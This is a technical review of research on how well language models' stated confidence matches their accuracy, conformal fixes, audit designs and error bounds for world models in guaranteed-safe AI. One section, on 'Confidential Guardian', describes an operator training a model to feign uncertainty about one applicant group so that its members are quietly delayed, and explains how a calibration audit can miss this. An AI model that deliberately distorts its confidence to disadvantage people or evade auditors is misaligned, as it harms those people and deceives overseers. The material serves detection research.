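Three small, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave nominal 99% intervals that contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%, so asking for a higher level barely changed it.

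Conformal prediction can correct a language model's stated intervals without changing the model. Each held-out question gets a score, which is the distance by which the correct answer lies outside the model's interval, or negative if it lies inside. The method then moves both ends of every new interval outwards by the score at the usual conformal rank.

Coverage then came close to the nominal level for all three models. Epstein and colleagues also scored the intervals by adding their width to a penalty for misses. At the 99% level, the repair lowered this score by 59% on average, so the reduction in misses more than made up for the extra width. But the repair widens every interval by the same number of powers of ten, whether the question is about a tennis serve or the weight of all the ants on Earth. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds only on average across questions, and it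 applies only to questions like those in the competition.

For GPT-4o-mini, Epstein and colleagues also tried building the intervals from the probabilities the model gave to each power of ten. This raised coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels without any held-out data, but the method has no guarantee, and coverage still falls well short at the 99% level.

They explain the overconfidence with a hypothesis they call the perception tunnel. Under this hypothesis, each answer draws on only a random slice of the probability distribution that the model has inferred, and the interval describes that slice instead of the whole. If the slice holds a share β of the probability, an interval with a nominal level of 1 − α has an actual coverage of β × (1 − α). With β = 0.65, coverage would be 59% at a nominal 90%, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%, close to the results for GPT-4o-mini.

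The hypothesis also implies a remedy. To get a 90% interval, the user asks the same question many times and takes the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. If the hypothesis is right, these percentiles converge to the correct limits of the whole distribution, whatever β is. But the flat coverage could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the models give much the same interval whatever confidence level the user asks for. The remedy also can't help if the whole distribution is in the wrong place.

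*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that the raw 95% intervals of every model it tested contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. More reasoning effort made the intervals wider but did not significantly improve coverage. In the failures on health statistics, the estimates tended to be too low, with a median of 18% where the true median was 40%. Slightly wider intervals around estimates that low would still miss many of the true values.

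### Percentages on easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues registered their plans in advance, then tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, which were hard for them, and underconfident on science trivia, which was easy.

This pattern arises whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. A model that always stated 88% would be overconfident on sets of questions where its accuracy was below 88%, and underconfident on the rest. The 9-point average gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, and would probably have been larger on a test with more hard questions.

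Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then asks it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US life tables. On average, the models stated a 34% probability of being right to within one year, when the true probability was 10%, and an 81% probability of being right to within 20 years, when the true probability was 92%.

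Models differed greatly on this test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence averaged 53%, close to the true figure of 54%, while Claude Haiku 3 stated 80% when the true figure was 53%. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15 for the six chat models.

Some of the study's exclusions could matter, because the dropped answers may have been the ones where models were least sure. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 answers in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", since they had set no rule for scoring them. They also kept only questions that every model had answered in the right format, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

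More recent models are still overconfident on hard questions. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) used two difficult multiple-choice tests, the text-only MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, which includes images. All eight models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated model, and by 59.6 points for the most overconfident. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, so the percentages were informative even though users could not take them literally.

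### The model's own answers

A language model's stated confidence in an answer can depend on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open-weight models a question with a possible answer, placed in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn, depending on how the model reported its confidence. Accuracy could not explain the difference because the answer was the same in both versions.

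This suggests an easy fix, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. The fix improved calibration when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried it, but their test favoured it. They asked about all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence would improve calibration. The same fix might make a chatbot that is right 80% of the time underconfident.

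Training a model for conversation harms its calibration more than the chat format does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration from the probabilities of the answer letters and found that this training raised calibration error by 13 points on average. The chat format added less than 3 points. Accuracy rose by about 5 points in total, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

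### Questions without a correct option

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions, some with notes warning that details might be missing. The strongest note lowered GPT-4o's average confidence only from 91% to 90%. The researchers treat this as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the notes removed no information from the questions, and GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall, so a well-calibrated model had little reason to lower its confidence.

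Their other experiment is better evidence. They replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which made every other option wrong. GPT-4o chose the new option in 38% of cases, more often than any other model, and GPT-5 chose it in 19%. (The wording may have put some models off, since the question still contained all its information and only the right option was missing.)

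GPT-5's stated confidence was more useful than its abstentions. It gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. A doctor who ignored answers with a stated confidence of 80% or less would therefore have received fewer than half as many wrong answers from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 abstained half as often.

### Adding a guarantee from outside

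The conformal repair of intervals has a counterpart for text, conformal factuality. In the version that Ye, Pan and Li describe in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), the user gets a set of answers that contains at least one correct answer with a stated probability, for example 90%:

1. Sample several answers to each calibration question, and let a second model, the verifier, score them. Lower scores are better.
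2. For each question, record the best score that any correct answer received.
3. Sort these scores and pick a threshold at the usual conformal rank.
4. For a new question, sample answers again and keep all those with scores up to the threshold.

No threshold can help if none of the sampled answers is correct. If that happens on more than 10% of questions, 90% coverage is impossible.

A single threshold fails on hard questions. Correct answers to these questions are rarer and score worse, so a threshold that is right on average often excludes them. On easy questions, the same threshold lets through more answers than necessary. In a simulation with ten difficulty groups and a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% overall but only 57.4% in the worst group.

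Ye and colleagues vary the threshold with each question's estimated difficulty. They set it by regression on the calibration scores, with a correction that preserves the conformal guarantee for any group the regression's inputs can describe. In the simulation, coverage in the worst group rose to 88.7%, and the average set shrank from 16.7 answers to 15.5. Most of the gain came from estimating difficulty, since the same kind of threshold without the conformal correction already reached 84.3%.

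Results on real questions were mixed. On GSM8K (school maths problems), with a 95% target, the single threshold kept 4.7 answers on average and had 80% coverage in the worst of five groups. The conditional version kept 2.4 answers and had 88% coverage in the worst group. Keeping only the top answer gave 96% coverage overall and 87% in the worst group, so the conditional version hardly helped. It was more useful on TriviaQA (general knowledge questions). With an 80% target, one variant raised coverage in the worse of two groups from 65% to 76%, while a baseline that kept a fixed number of top answers reached 70% with sets of about the same size.

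Ye and colleagues used the same difficulty estimates to set the thresholds and to form the test groups. Their results therefore don't show what happens in groups that those estimates fail to distinguish, such as hard questions about a rare disease that the verifier scores as easy.

### Manipulated confidence

Small changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning can also shift a model's confidence. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) used such changes to lower average confidence by up to 30%, but the answers often changed too. The experiment that placed answers in either the model's or the user's turn is therefore better evidence that confidence can change when the answer doesn't.

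The operator of a model may also have a reason to distort the model's confidence. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to appear unsure about them, then sends every "uncertain" case to a slow manual review.

They demonstrated this with data on loans. The target group was applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted money for home improvement, about 2% of the data. Training pushed the model's confidence in the correct answer towards

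ε + (1 − ε)/C,

where C is the number of possible answers. With two answers and ε = 0.2, the target is 60%, which is low but still enough for the model to choose the right answer. Accuracy for the group stayed at about 94%, so a test of accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

In the proposed check, an auditor supplies labelled cases, sorts them into bins by the model's confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. A cryptographic proof shows that the confidence scores come from the lender's model without revealing the model. The gap in the affected bin was 11 points, smaller than the 34 points expected for the target group alone, probably because the bin also contained applicants for whom the model's low confidence reflected real uncertainty.

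The check fails if the auditor's cases include too few from the target group. It also can't distinguish tampering from innocent miscalibration. This limitation is a serious problem for language models. The manipulation raised the loan model's expected calibration error from 0.9 to only 2.9 points, whereas Claude Sonnet 5's was 10.8 points on MMMU-Pro. An auditor of a language model would therefore have to compare confidence with accuracy separately for each group an operator might want to disadvantage.

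Rabanser and colleagues tested classifiers, not language models. The cryptographic proof took 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model and an estimated 333 seconds per photograph for an image classifier, so it would probably be impractical for a large language model. The manipulation might be easier in a language model, because a hidden instruction to sound unsure about certain users' questions could be enough.

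### An audit with numbers

Suppose the engineering firm wants to buy a chatbot for its engineers, who will rely on its answers when it states high confidence. An audit could go as follows:

1. Fix the claim: when the chatbot states 90% confidence or more, at least 90% of its answers are correct, in each of 40 families of questions. Fix the model version and the exact prompt too, and decide how to score hedges and refusals.
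2. Define the families by combining eight subjects, such as welding or safety standards, with five tasks, such as calculating a load or noticing that a question lacks a necessary detail. Write a rule for drawing questions from each family.
3. Search for the worst families. Ask questions from each family until the chatbot has given 25 answers with at least 90% confidence, and have engineers mark these 1,000 answers.
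4. Take the three families with the most errors and collect 200 new high-confidence answers from each. Reject the claim if any of the three has 30 or more errors.
5. Report the results together with what the audit did not search.

The new questions in step 4 are essential because of the winner's curse. Even if accuracy were exactly 90% in all 40 families, the worst would, by chance, appear only about 75% accurate in the search. With the limit of 30 errors in 200, the risk of rejecting a true claim is at most 5% across the three families, and a family with 80% accuracy fails 97% of the time.

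The search is the weak part of this design. If one family has 80% accuracy and the other 39 have exactly 90%, the search ranks the bad one among the three worst only about half the time. If the bad family has 70% accuracy, this rises to about 85%. Extra money would therefore help more in step 3 than in step 4. The auditor could also steer the search within a family towards confident errors, much as falsification tools use robustness scores, or look for unlisted groups with the excess-risk test. An e-process would let the auditor stop early when a family is clearly bad.

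The report should give the share of questions on which the chatbot stated at least 90% confidence, because a chatbot that never does so can't fail the audit. It should also state how little the audit established about the other 37 families. Two errors in 25 answers, for example, are compatible with a true accuracy of 77%. The list of what nobody searched might include long conversations, technical drawings, questions in other languages and any later version of the model.

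### Marking the answers

Engineers may have to mark as many as 1,600 answers for this audit. If the firm only wants to know overall accuracy, they can mark fewer, as long as the answers are picked at random. Suppose an engineer marks 200 of 8,000 answers and finds 160 correct. If the engineer chose those 200 by hand, the firm can conclude from the marks alone only that overall accuracy is between 2% and 99.5%, since the other 7,800 answers could all be wrong or all be right.

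Stated confidence can make random sampling a little more efficient, even if it is badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues divided GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro into groups by stated confidence and sampled from each. When they marked 200 answers, drawn from the groups in proportion to their size, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, whereas a simple random sample would have an error of about 2.8. Drawing the same number of answers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in one or two groups and the sample contained too few of them.

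A second language model can mark answers too, but it makes mistakes that the auditor has to correct for. If the judge accepts a share s of correct answers and a share a of wrong ones, and accepts a share q of all answers, then

true accuracy = (q − a)/(s − a).

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it accepted 65% of a model's answers, that model's corrected accuracy would be (0.65 − 0.40)/(0.84 − 0.40), or about 57%. Dividing by 0.44 more than doubles any error in the numerator, and people still have to mark many answers to measure the two acceptance rates. Choi and colleagues calculated that a judge would save human marking in only 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, even with unlimited judgements by the judge model and the best possible choice of answers for people to mark.

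### Paraphrases are not new cases

It is tempting to enlarge an audit by rewording questions, but versions of one question are like hooks from one melt of steel. A chatbot that wrongly believes a certain steel stays tough at −30 °C will probably get most of them wrong. For m versions of each question, with a correlation r between the results, the effective sample size is

number of answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

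If 50 questions are each asked in 20 versions, and answers to versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 62 independent ones. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, not the 0.9 you would get by treating all the answers as independent. Answers to different questions about the same paragraph of a manual can also be correlated, which causes the same problem.

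The auditor can allow for this by treating all the answers to one question as a unit. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on computer tasks before attempting them, and repeated each task several times. It calculated error bars by resampling whole tasks, with all their attempts, 1,000 times. Paraphrases are still useful for checking whether rewording a question changes the stated confidence. The auditor should keep all versions of a question together, either in the search data or in the final test data.

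### When experts have no answer

Experts can't mark answers to questions that nobody has solved, but an auditor can test a model's stated confidence in several other ways. One is to ask about outcomes with known probabilities, as LifeEval does with ages at death. Another is to write questions whose right response is known, for example by removing a fact needed to answer them.

A model can also predict its own success at a task whose result people can check. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. They excluded 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the other 87. When a conjecture it resolved was paired with one it didn't, the resolved one had the higher stated probability about 71%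 of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This measures only how well the model ranked the conjectures. The result would be the same if every stated probability were 30 points too high, so it isn't evidence that the percentages were accurate.

Contradictions can show that a chatbot's stated confidence is too high even if nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose the auditor asks each question twice, in separate conversations, and the chatbot states at least 90% confidence both times. If the two answers are incompatible, at least one is wrong. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time can contradict itself on at most 20% of the questions. If it contradicts itself on 30%, its accuracy is at most 85%. Consistent answers prove much less, because they may all be wrong.

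Finally, the auditor can test the model on similar questions that have known answers. It is doubtful that the results carry over to questions that experts can't answer, because those are probably harder and overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty. Good calibration on the answerable questions would therefore be only weak evidence about the others, though poor calibration would be a strong warning.

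## World models with claimed error bounds

A world model predicts what will happen next, including the effects of actions. Robots and software agents use these models to compare plans before carrying one out. Some researchers also want to base safety guarantees for powerful AI systems on world models, which works only if the models' errors have a known limit.

### Proofs about a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a safety guarantee with three components:

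- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that an action meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose the engineering firm lets an AI system control a crane. The specification requires the load on a hook to always stay below the hook's breaking load. The world model gives a breaking load between 46 and 54 kilonewtons for one hook and a load of 40 kilonewtons during a lift, so the verifier approves the lift. But if the hook is cold and breaks at 38 kilonewtons, the load falls, even though every step of the proof is correct.

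According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. A robot that makes 15 decisions a second takes 54,000 steps an hour, so a 99% guarantee for one hour needs an ε of about one in 5.4 million. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that ε is this low takes about 16 million independent steps without an error. The robot would take that many steps in 12 days, but consecutive steps are far from independent. The test steps also have to come from the situations that the robot's future plans will lead to.

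### A limit on harm in each situation

Learned models can be confidently wrong in new situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using many possible models and weighting them by how well they fit the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out a limit on the probability of harm from a particular action in a particular context. They call each possible model a theory. For one lift on a cold day, the firm might have these four:

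| Theory | Probability, given the data | Predicted chance that the load falls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 30% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average is 4.9%, but if theory C is true, the real risk is six times higher. Bengio and colleagues therefore set the limit at the risk under the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and every more probable theory. With α = 0.05, theories A, B and C qualify, and the limit is 30%. With α = 0.01, theory D also qualifies, and the limit is 90%. With α = 0.1, only A and B qualify, and the limit is 2%, which is lower than the weighted average.

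If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk stays within the limit at all times and in all contexts. This holds even if the data come from changing conditions, which makes the guarantee much stronger than a marginal one. But the true theory has to be on the list of theories, and the longer the list, the smaller α usually has to be.

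Bengio and colleagues tried this in a simulated game with 1,024 equally likely theories, where a δ of 5% requires an α below 0.00005. An agent chose among ten actions, and the game ended in an explosion if the reward exceeded a threshold. When α was near zero, the rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was near one because the rule rarely rejected anything.

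At large values of α, the estimated risk was still above the true risk more often than the theory required. But for actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, the estimate was usually too low, and the overestimates came from less dangerous actions. The theorem doesn't cover these values of α, so the results don't refute it. A developer would still be tempted to use them, because the agent can then get something done.

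More data can't fix every problem with the list of theories. For example, one theory may predict whether harm occurs and another only whether someone records it, and the two make identical predictions as long as the recording works.

### Sound but incomplete models

Critics doubt that anyone can validate such a model. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

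Dickson also considers a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless to people, which he thinks would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a guarantee about the harmfulness of sequences, but also a narrower one, that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. The narrower guarantee needs no model of the human body, but it doesn't cover unlisted pathogens.

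*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model must be sound but need not be complete, meaning that everything it states must be true but it can leave many details out. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is sound whether the temperature is 20 or 49. Similarly, the firm's model could put the breaking load of any hook between 20 and 60 kilonewtons without describing how steel turns brittle.

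This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection. A wide bound is easier to satisfy than a narrow one, but it is still a hard bound, and measurements can't rule out an exception between the measured points without an assumption such as smoothness. The wider bound also means the verifier can now approve only lifts below 20 kilonewtons.

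Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI system can plan well enough to be a serious danger, it must be possible to build accurate world models. But those models might not be accurate enough for a safety proof. A system can do serious harm with a single plan that works, while a proof of its safety requires a model that is right about every plan it might choose.

A test to decide between the two sides would have to measure both soundness and usefulness. The model's builders would publish its bounds for a specific task, such as lifting with one type of crane. Independent testers would then search for real outcomes outside those bounds, as in conformance testing, concentrating on actions that a planner prefers. The builders would also report how many of the necessary lifts the verifier approves, because a model whose bounds include every outcome is sound but gives the verifier no basis for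 approving any lift. If testers soon find a counterexample for every model that lets the verifier approve enough lifts, the critics are right about cranes. If a long search finds none for one of these models, that is good evidence that the proposal works for cranes, though the strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

One example in the reply, a simulation Google DeepMind used to train a table-tennis robot, meets only half of this standard. The simulation represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. It is useful, since the robot beats most people, but it has no certified limit on its error.

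Dalrymple and colleagues and the reply both recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup controller when observations differ from the model's predictions. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup can still rescue the system over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving a whole plan safe. But this works only if the first visible error comes early enough for a rescue, and the claim that the backup can rescue the system also depends on a model.

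### Proof-Carrying Materials

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Materials*, provide the most direct trial of the three-part scheme so far. Their world models are machine-learned interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Researchers use these to screen large numbers of candidate materials, because the standard physics calculation, density functional theory (DFT), can take minutes or hours for each one. DFT serves as the ground truth. The audit works as follows:

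1. Start with a claim, for example that the potential CHGNet is reliable for materials with atomic numbers up to 83. An error above 2 electronvolts per atom counts as a failure.
2. Search for failures with 200 queries, using methods that range from random sampling to language models that see the earlier results.
3. Narrow the claimed region, using the range of cases that passed.
4. Write the narrowed claim and its assumptions in the proof language Lean, which checks that the conclusion follows from them.

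In one search, the 47th query showed that CHGNet's error for a form of brass was 10.5 electronvolts per atom. The audit eventually reduced the maximum atomic number to 70 and added limits on atomic mass and electrical properties.

Basu and Chakraborty begin their case for such audits by reporting that CHGNet, as the only filter for stability, found just 7% of the stable materials in a benchmark of 25,000 (a recall of 0.07). But this result depends heavily on what counts as passing the filter. In another of their tests, which accepted a material if the predicted forces were moderate, CHGNet's recall was 0.68.

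They also checked whether users could have used the model's uncertainty to anticipate failures. For each of 200 materials, they shifted the atoms slightly five times and measured how much the predictions varied. The correlation between this variation and failure was 0.039, practically zero. With 200 materials, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.18, so this measure is unlikely to be much use as a warning. The result doesn't rule out other measures of uncertainty.

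Finding failures in the benchmark was too easy to be a good test of search methods, because 93.2% of the cases already counted as failures.

| Search method | Queries that found a failure | Distinct materials found |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread points (Sobol sequence) | 87% | 138 |
| Random sampling | 86% | 123 |
| Rule of thumb | 86% | 61 |
| Seven language models | 86–100% | 5–30 each |

The language models repeatedly proposed the same few materials. One had a perfect failure rate but found only five materials. But together, the models found 36 stable materials that CHGNet wrongly rejects and the other methods missed.

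Some of the evidence also comes from artificial structures. Basu and Chakraborty compared three potentials on 5,000 materials after placing the atoms at positions derived from the golden ratio instead of their natural ones. CHGNet predicted extreme forces for 31% of these structures and the other two potentials for more than 70%. A potential that gets such arrangements wrong may still be accurate for real crystals. When they used CHGNet to move the atoms of 20 such structures to better positions, the energy fell by 4 to 15 electronvolts per atom. A correct model would also predict a large drop in energy from such unnatural positions, so this doesn't prove, as they claim, that CHGNet misrepresents these materials.

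The narrowed region may be hardly safer than the original. In one comparison, it contained 97 materials and had a "precision" of 7.2%. The similar overall pass rate of 6.8% suggests that this is the share of those materials for which CHGNet is reliable. If so, CHGNet failed on 90 of the 97.

Lean can't detect this, because it checks the reasoning and not the physical premises. One of the proofs shows that if the potential is within 2 electronvolts per atom of DFT, and DFT is within 0.1 of the truth, then the potential is within 2.1 of the truth. The reasoning is correct, but the first premise is the claim that needed testing. Even if the limit of 2 held, it would be of little use for screening, because the study's threshold for stability is 0.025 electronvolts per atom, 80 times smaller.

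The audit's most useful product is a statistical model that predicts failures from a material's composition and a few other properties. In a test on 10,000 materials kept out of the audit, where failing meant having extreme predicted forces, the model gave a failing material a higher risk than a passing one about 94% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty then simulated a search for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, among 647 candidates. CHGNet alone found 244 of the 488 stable ones. Adding DFT calculations for the 130 riskiest candidates raised this to 306. A protocol with two potentials and 130 randomly chosen DFT calculations found 296, so most of the gain didn't depend on the audit.

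### Plans that an optimiser selects

A planner looks for the plan with the best predicted result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that this can favour actions about which the model is too optimistic, another case of the winner's curse. *World Action Planner* (2026) points out that a video model can be accurate almost everywhere and still predict one contact that never happens, and that this single error can reverse the comparison between two plans.

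Several methods from 2026 use conformal prediction to bound a world model's error. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) measures how far real paths depart from predicted ones and tightens the planner's safety constraints accordingly. If the bound is 30 centimetres, the robot plans to stay an extra 30 centimetres away from every obstacle. The guarantee holds on average over planning problems like those used for calibration.

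*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses recordings of expert behaviour to calibrate error limits for models that predict a compressed description of camera images. It assumes that the planner will encounter situations similar to those recorded, but a planner that optimises may well reach different ones. The calibration cases also come from the same recordings that trained the models, so the measured errors are probably too small. For one of the three tasks, handling a rope, the nominal level was only 60%.

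Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, separate average validity from validity for selected plans. Their agent switches from a reference plan to a new one only if

predicted gain − limit on the model's error − limit on the estimation error > 0.

If the model's error bound comes from conformal prediction at the 95% level and there is no estimation error, the agent accepts a harmful plan in at most 5% of all requests. But if it accepts a plan in only 10% of requests, half of the accepted plans could be harmful without breaking the guarantee. Changing how the agent selects plans also changes the population of requests, so the old calibration no longer applies.

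Zhu and colleagues also describe a certificate that stays valid however the agent selects its plans. For a task with D states and m combinations of state and action, the tester tries every combination n times. With probability at least 1 − α, all the observed transition frequencies are then within

√((D × ln 2 + ln(4m/α)) / (2n))

of the true probabilities at once. Since this covers the whole model, no choice of plan can escape it.

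Even a small task takes millions of trials. With 100 states, four actions in each and α = 0.05, getting within 0.05 takes about 16,000 trials for each combination of state and action, or 6.4 million in all. Even then, for ten-step plans with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the agent must subtract 4.5 points from a predicted gain that can't exceed 10. Reducing that deduction to half a point would take over 500 million trials. A robot that sees the world through a camera faces far too many states to use this method.

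In their tests on software tools, blindly trusting a world model was harmful. On one benchmark, a small language model succeeded in 69% of tasks by itself, 23% when it always followed the world model, and 78% with the new rule. These success rates support selective trust, but they don't measure how often a certified plan turned out worse than its reference.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) offers a certificate that accounts for how far the planner strays from the training data. The certificate compares the planner with rules that always take the same action, so a certified planner may still be much worse than a good one.

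When a plan fails, the cause may be the planner rather than the world model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) separates these causes by trying another planner with the same model and computing budget. If the first planner fails in 40% of tasks and the second in 25%, then poor search by the first planner caused failures in at least 15% of tasks.

### Measuring the error during use

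A robot can also check its world model as it works. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compare each prediction with what the robot's sensors then show. The robot keeps a running limit on the prediction error, raising it when an error exceeds the limit and lowering it when errors stay within it. Before each action, the robot looks for the most dangerous outcome within that limit and switches to a safer policy if the danger is too great.

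In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. A rival method relied on disagreement among several learned models, but the models all made similar wrong predictions, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's method responded to a sharp rise in the observed prediction error and steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested four methods on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs that replayed recorded movements. When the camera images arrived late, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best rival.

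The statistical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the running limit is within 17/T of the 20% target after T steps. At 15 steps a second, that share could be about 36% after seven seconds and about 22% after a minute. The guarantee holds whatever the robot does, but it covers only the average over time, so the misses could all come just before an accident.

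The method also caps the limit, because otherwise the robot would have to guard against impossible situations. With the cap used on the real arm, the guarantee allows misses on up to 45% of steps, plus 17/T, and holds with only 75% probability. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the method starts to change the robot's behaviour. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method reacts to errors and doesn't formally guarantee safety. If the first wrong prediction concerns an action that can't be undone, the robot will detect the error too late.
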